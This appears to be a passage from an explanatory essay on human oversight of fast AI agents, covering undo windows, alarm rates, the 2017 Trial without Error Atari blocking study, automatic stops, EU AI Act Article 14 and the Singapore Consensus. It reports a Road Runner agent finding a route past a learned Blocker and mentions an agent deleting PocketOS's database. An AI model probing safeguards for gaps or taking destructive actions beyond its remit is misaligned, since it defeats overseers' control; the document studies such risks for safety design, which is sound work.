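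Undo lets an action take effect immediately but keeps a way to reverse it. It is more convenient than a delay because correct actions don't have to wait, but a wrong action can do some harm before anyone reverses it. If Railway's 48-hour undo had covered the deletion of PocketOS's data, PocketOS could have restored the data itself, but its customers would still have had no bookings until then.

The undo period should be long enough for the people responsible to notice a mistake. Forty-eight hours is enough for a team that checks its systems every morning, but not for one that takes weekends off. There are 64 hours between 5 pm on Friday and 9 am on Monday, so a deletion made as the team left on Friday would be permanent before anyone returned.

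None of these methods can reverse effects that have left the system. A company can restore a deleted file, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read or a password that someone has copied. Reversing an early action can also leave later ones wrong. If an agent changes a price at 9 am and then processes 300 orders, restoring the old price doesn't correct the orders.

The agent also must not be able to remove the protection. If it can permanently empty the folder where deleted files go, H drops to almost zero. Keeping old copies takes up storage, and a staging copy can differ from the real system, so a mistake may not show up in it. Some deletions need to be permanent, for example when a customer asks a company to erase their personal data.

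### Earlier warnings

A warning lets a person begin to notice and judge a problem sooner, perhaps before the agent acts. If a person takes two minutes to respond and the warning comes 90 seconds before the action, they finish responding only 30 seconds after the action. Software could give such a warning when an agent writes a risky plan or first gets access to a live database.

Harmful actions are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful actions but flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, it gives an average of about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

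At 600 actions an hour, this means about six alarms an hour, which take only six minutes to check if each needs one minute. The main problem is that a person who has dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. Herrmann notes that systems for predicting machine failures often give false alarms when a company first introduces them, and that staff would make unnecessary repairs if they took every alarm seriously.

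If H is very short, a warning can come too late to help. A detector that examines a command just as the agent issues it can't give a person two minutes' notice. It can help only if it also holds the command, which makes it a gate.

### Testing human blocking on Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent could learn a task without ever making a serious mistake. This is difficult because an agent with no prior knowledge normally learns to avoid a bad action only by trying it or a similar one.

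In their method, a person saw the current state and the agent's proposed action at each step, before the action reached the game. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. This also avoids attributing the penalty to the wrong action, because it applies to the one the person has just blocked.

The researchers chose one outcome in each of three Atari games to count as a catastrophe:

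| Game | Catastrophe | Rate with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent moves its paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent's character dies on the first level | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, blocking reduced the catastrophe rate by a factor of 50.

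Two of the researchers did the blocking, watching every frame for about 4.5 hours with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. They then trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate their decisions. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, and the games ran at normal speed. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little, since a missed catastrophe was worse than a needless interruption.

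They also tested agents that received a large penalty for a catastrophe but were free to cause one, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it continues to train. Once the agent learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it stopped receiving penalties there and gradually forgot the danger. Even after it mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. An agent that has behaved well for a long time may therefore still need a safeguard if it continues to learn.

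The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. In Road Runner, however, an early version of the Blocker failed. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where this agent could score more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the pursuing Coyote. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because that position looked so different from the others.

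The death rate then rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers found mistakes in their labels for the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A few human errors had led to many deaths because the agent kept trying actions until it found one that the Blocker let through.

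### The labour cost of teaching a substitute

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time, C, with the formula

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

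The oversight took little time only because the agent started out incompetent. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, collecting 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching without a break. They estimate at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the places where it could fall.

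The formula gives even worse results for a careful software agent. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, each review takes a minute, and the Blocker needs 120 examples of dangerous actions, then collecting them takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Today's language models can start from a written description of what to block, so they probably need far fewer examples. Developers can also plant dangerous commands instead of waiting for them to occur.

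Saunders and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the human time needed, such as seeking out catastrophes early in training and asking for human attention only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. With the second method, the software that decides when to ask must never miss a new kind of danger.

The games were also easy cases because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. When a player loses a point in Pong, by contrast, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier, in which case blocking the final action would not help. The method also requires a task slow enough for a person to intervene. People can slow down a computer task, but then the agent may take too long to learn.

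### Automatic stops and their rules

An automatic stop can act within a very short H because it doesn't wait for a person. Some stops are simple, such as a spending limit or an access token that doesn't work on the live database. Others have to judge each case, as the Blocker does. The robotics method in *UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further by training a second agent alongside the first. The second agent decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person can still take over in an emergency, but that safeguard depends on the person's response time.

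When software detects a dangerous command, it makes a large difference whether it blocks the command or asks the user. Anthropic's automatic check caught 83% of the real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. If an agent issued 100 such commands at that detection rate, automatic blocking would stop 83 of them. Asking the user about each detected command would stop only about 11, if users refused as often as Anthropic's paid testers did. People would probably pay more attention to rare, specific warnings than to routine prompts, but they would have to refuse far more often to match automatic blocking.

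Blocking also stops legitimate work. Users who can override every block with one click may do so out of habit, and those who can't may give the job to a less restricted tool.

A more fundamental objection is that automatic stops don't need a person to react in time, but they still need people to have set the right rules. Uber's engineers had chosen to suppress hard braking for one second, and Knight Capital hadn't connected its account limit to the software that sent orders. In both cases, people had made a bad decision long before the emergency, and software carried it out faster than anyone could correct it.

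The objection is right that writing a rule only moves the question, but the move is useful because it gives people more time. They can spend several weeks writing a rule, testing it on old logs and asking colleagues to criticise it, whereas they may have only seconds to judge a live command. The objection is strongest for situations that nobody foresaw. A person may recognise a new danger that no rule describes, while a fixed rule lets it through every time, and a learning agent may come to exploit the gap, as one did in Road Runner.

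### Whether people can oversee fast agents in real time

One pessimistic argument is that some actions leave too little time for human judgement. If a command destroys data as soon as it runs, a person has no time to read it, even with a better screen. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that a rollback may also fail. Herrmann adds that people who use many automated processes at once will have neither the time nor the capacity to control each one continuously.

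Gaube and colleagues, who propose a framework for effective oversight, accept that oversight is sometimes not humanly possible. They warn that a poor design can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A company could then blame an employee for missing a command that nobody could have stopped.

Optimists reply that designers can change most of these conditions. They can't delay a falling object, but they can make a database keep deleted files or a payment system hold a payment for an hour. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They want developers to add pauses at important points and build displays that help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise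 fatigue and help them keep the skills they need to judge the work.

Mitchell and colleagues also explain why some human judgement has to happen while the agent is running. Developers can't list everything a flexible agent might do, so they can't test it all in advance, and people who read only the final output miss many errors. Mitchell and colleagues base their proposals on research into older automated systems and human-computer interaction, and it is still uncertain how much each one would improve people's decisions about software agents.

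The two sides partly mean different things by real-time oversight. The pessimists are right that a person watching a fast agent is too slow to stop an irreversible action after it has begun. Most of the optimists' remedies make the agent wait or make its actions reversible, rather than making that person faster.

People still disagree about how often designers can make an agent wait for human review without losing the benefits of its speed. If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible and software can identify them, a person can review them all in a few minutes an hour. If danger depends on context that software often misses, the software has to hold far more actions, and the reviewers fall behind. The acceptable delay also depends on the task. A company can hold a software update until the morning, but an agent defending a network against an attack may do more harm by waiting than by acting.

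### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

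- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement is there because an immediate halt isn't always safe. An agent that stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another leaves the accounts wrong. The time it needs to finish or reverse the transfer is part of S.

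Article 14 doesn't set a maximum response time or require providers to compare L with H. The word "effectively" arguably implies such a comparison, since a stop button that nobody can press in time isn't effective. But a provider would have to work out the necessary speed itself. EU rules on automated trading are more specific and require an alert within five seconds.

The article requires human approval before action in one case. If a high-risk system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, the organisation using it may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

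The Council of the European Union gave 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 as the original dates for most of the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under certain EU product laws | From 2 August 2028 |
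| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already on the market |

Many software agents will fall outside Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but lists other rules for ordinary coding agents. The article would therefore probably not have applied to the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, even if it had been in force.

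Technical standards could supply the missing detail about timing. As of early 2026, the draft standard that covers human oversight had not reached public consultation, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the broader criticism that the Act's approach to oversight doesn't suit systems designed to run without people.

### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

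The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a voluntary document that followed an international meeting on AI safety in May. More than 100 people from companies, universities, governments and other organisations contributed. Its main report sets research priorities, and a companion report recommends ways to manage the risks of agents.

The companion report accepts that people can't approve every action in a long and complex task. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any time, using controls the agent can't tamper with. The response can start with slowing the agent down, then move to pausing it, isolating it and finally shutting it down completely. Whoever controls the environment the agent works in should also be able to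 reverse the agent's effects.

Among these recommendations, slowing an agent lengthens Δ, and reversing its actions lengthens H. But the guidance on interruption and human oversight doesn't set a limit for L or provide a way to check that people can respond within H. Under this guidance, organisations choose their own thresholds for intervening, according to the risk.

The companion report also suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would save review time, but a good record is weak evidence that an agent won't cause a rare disaster. If each action independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, the agent has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 actions without causing any. At 600 actions an hour, that would take about 17 hours. An organisation would therefore need a much longer record before it stopped requiring approval for irreversible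 actions. It could relax the requirement for reversible actions sooner because people would still have time to correct a mistake.
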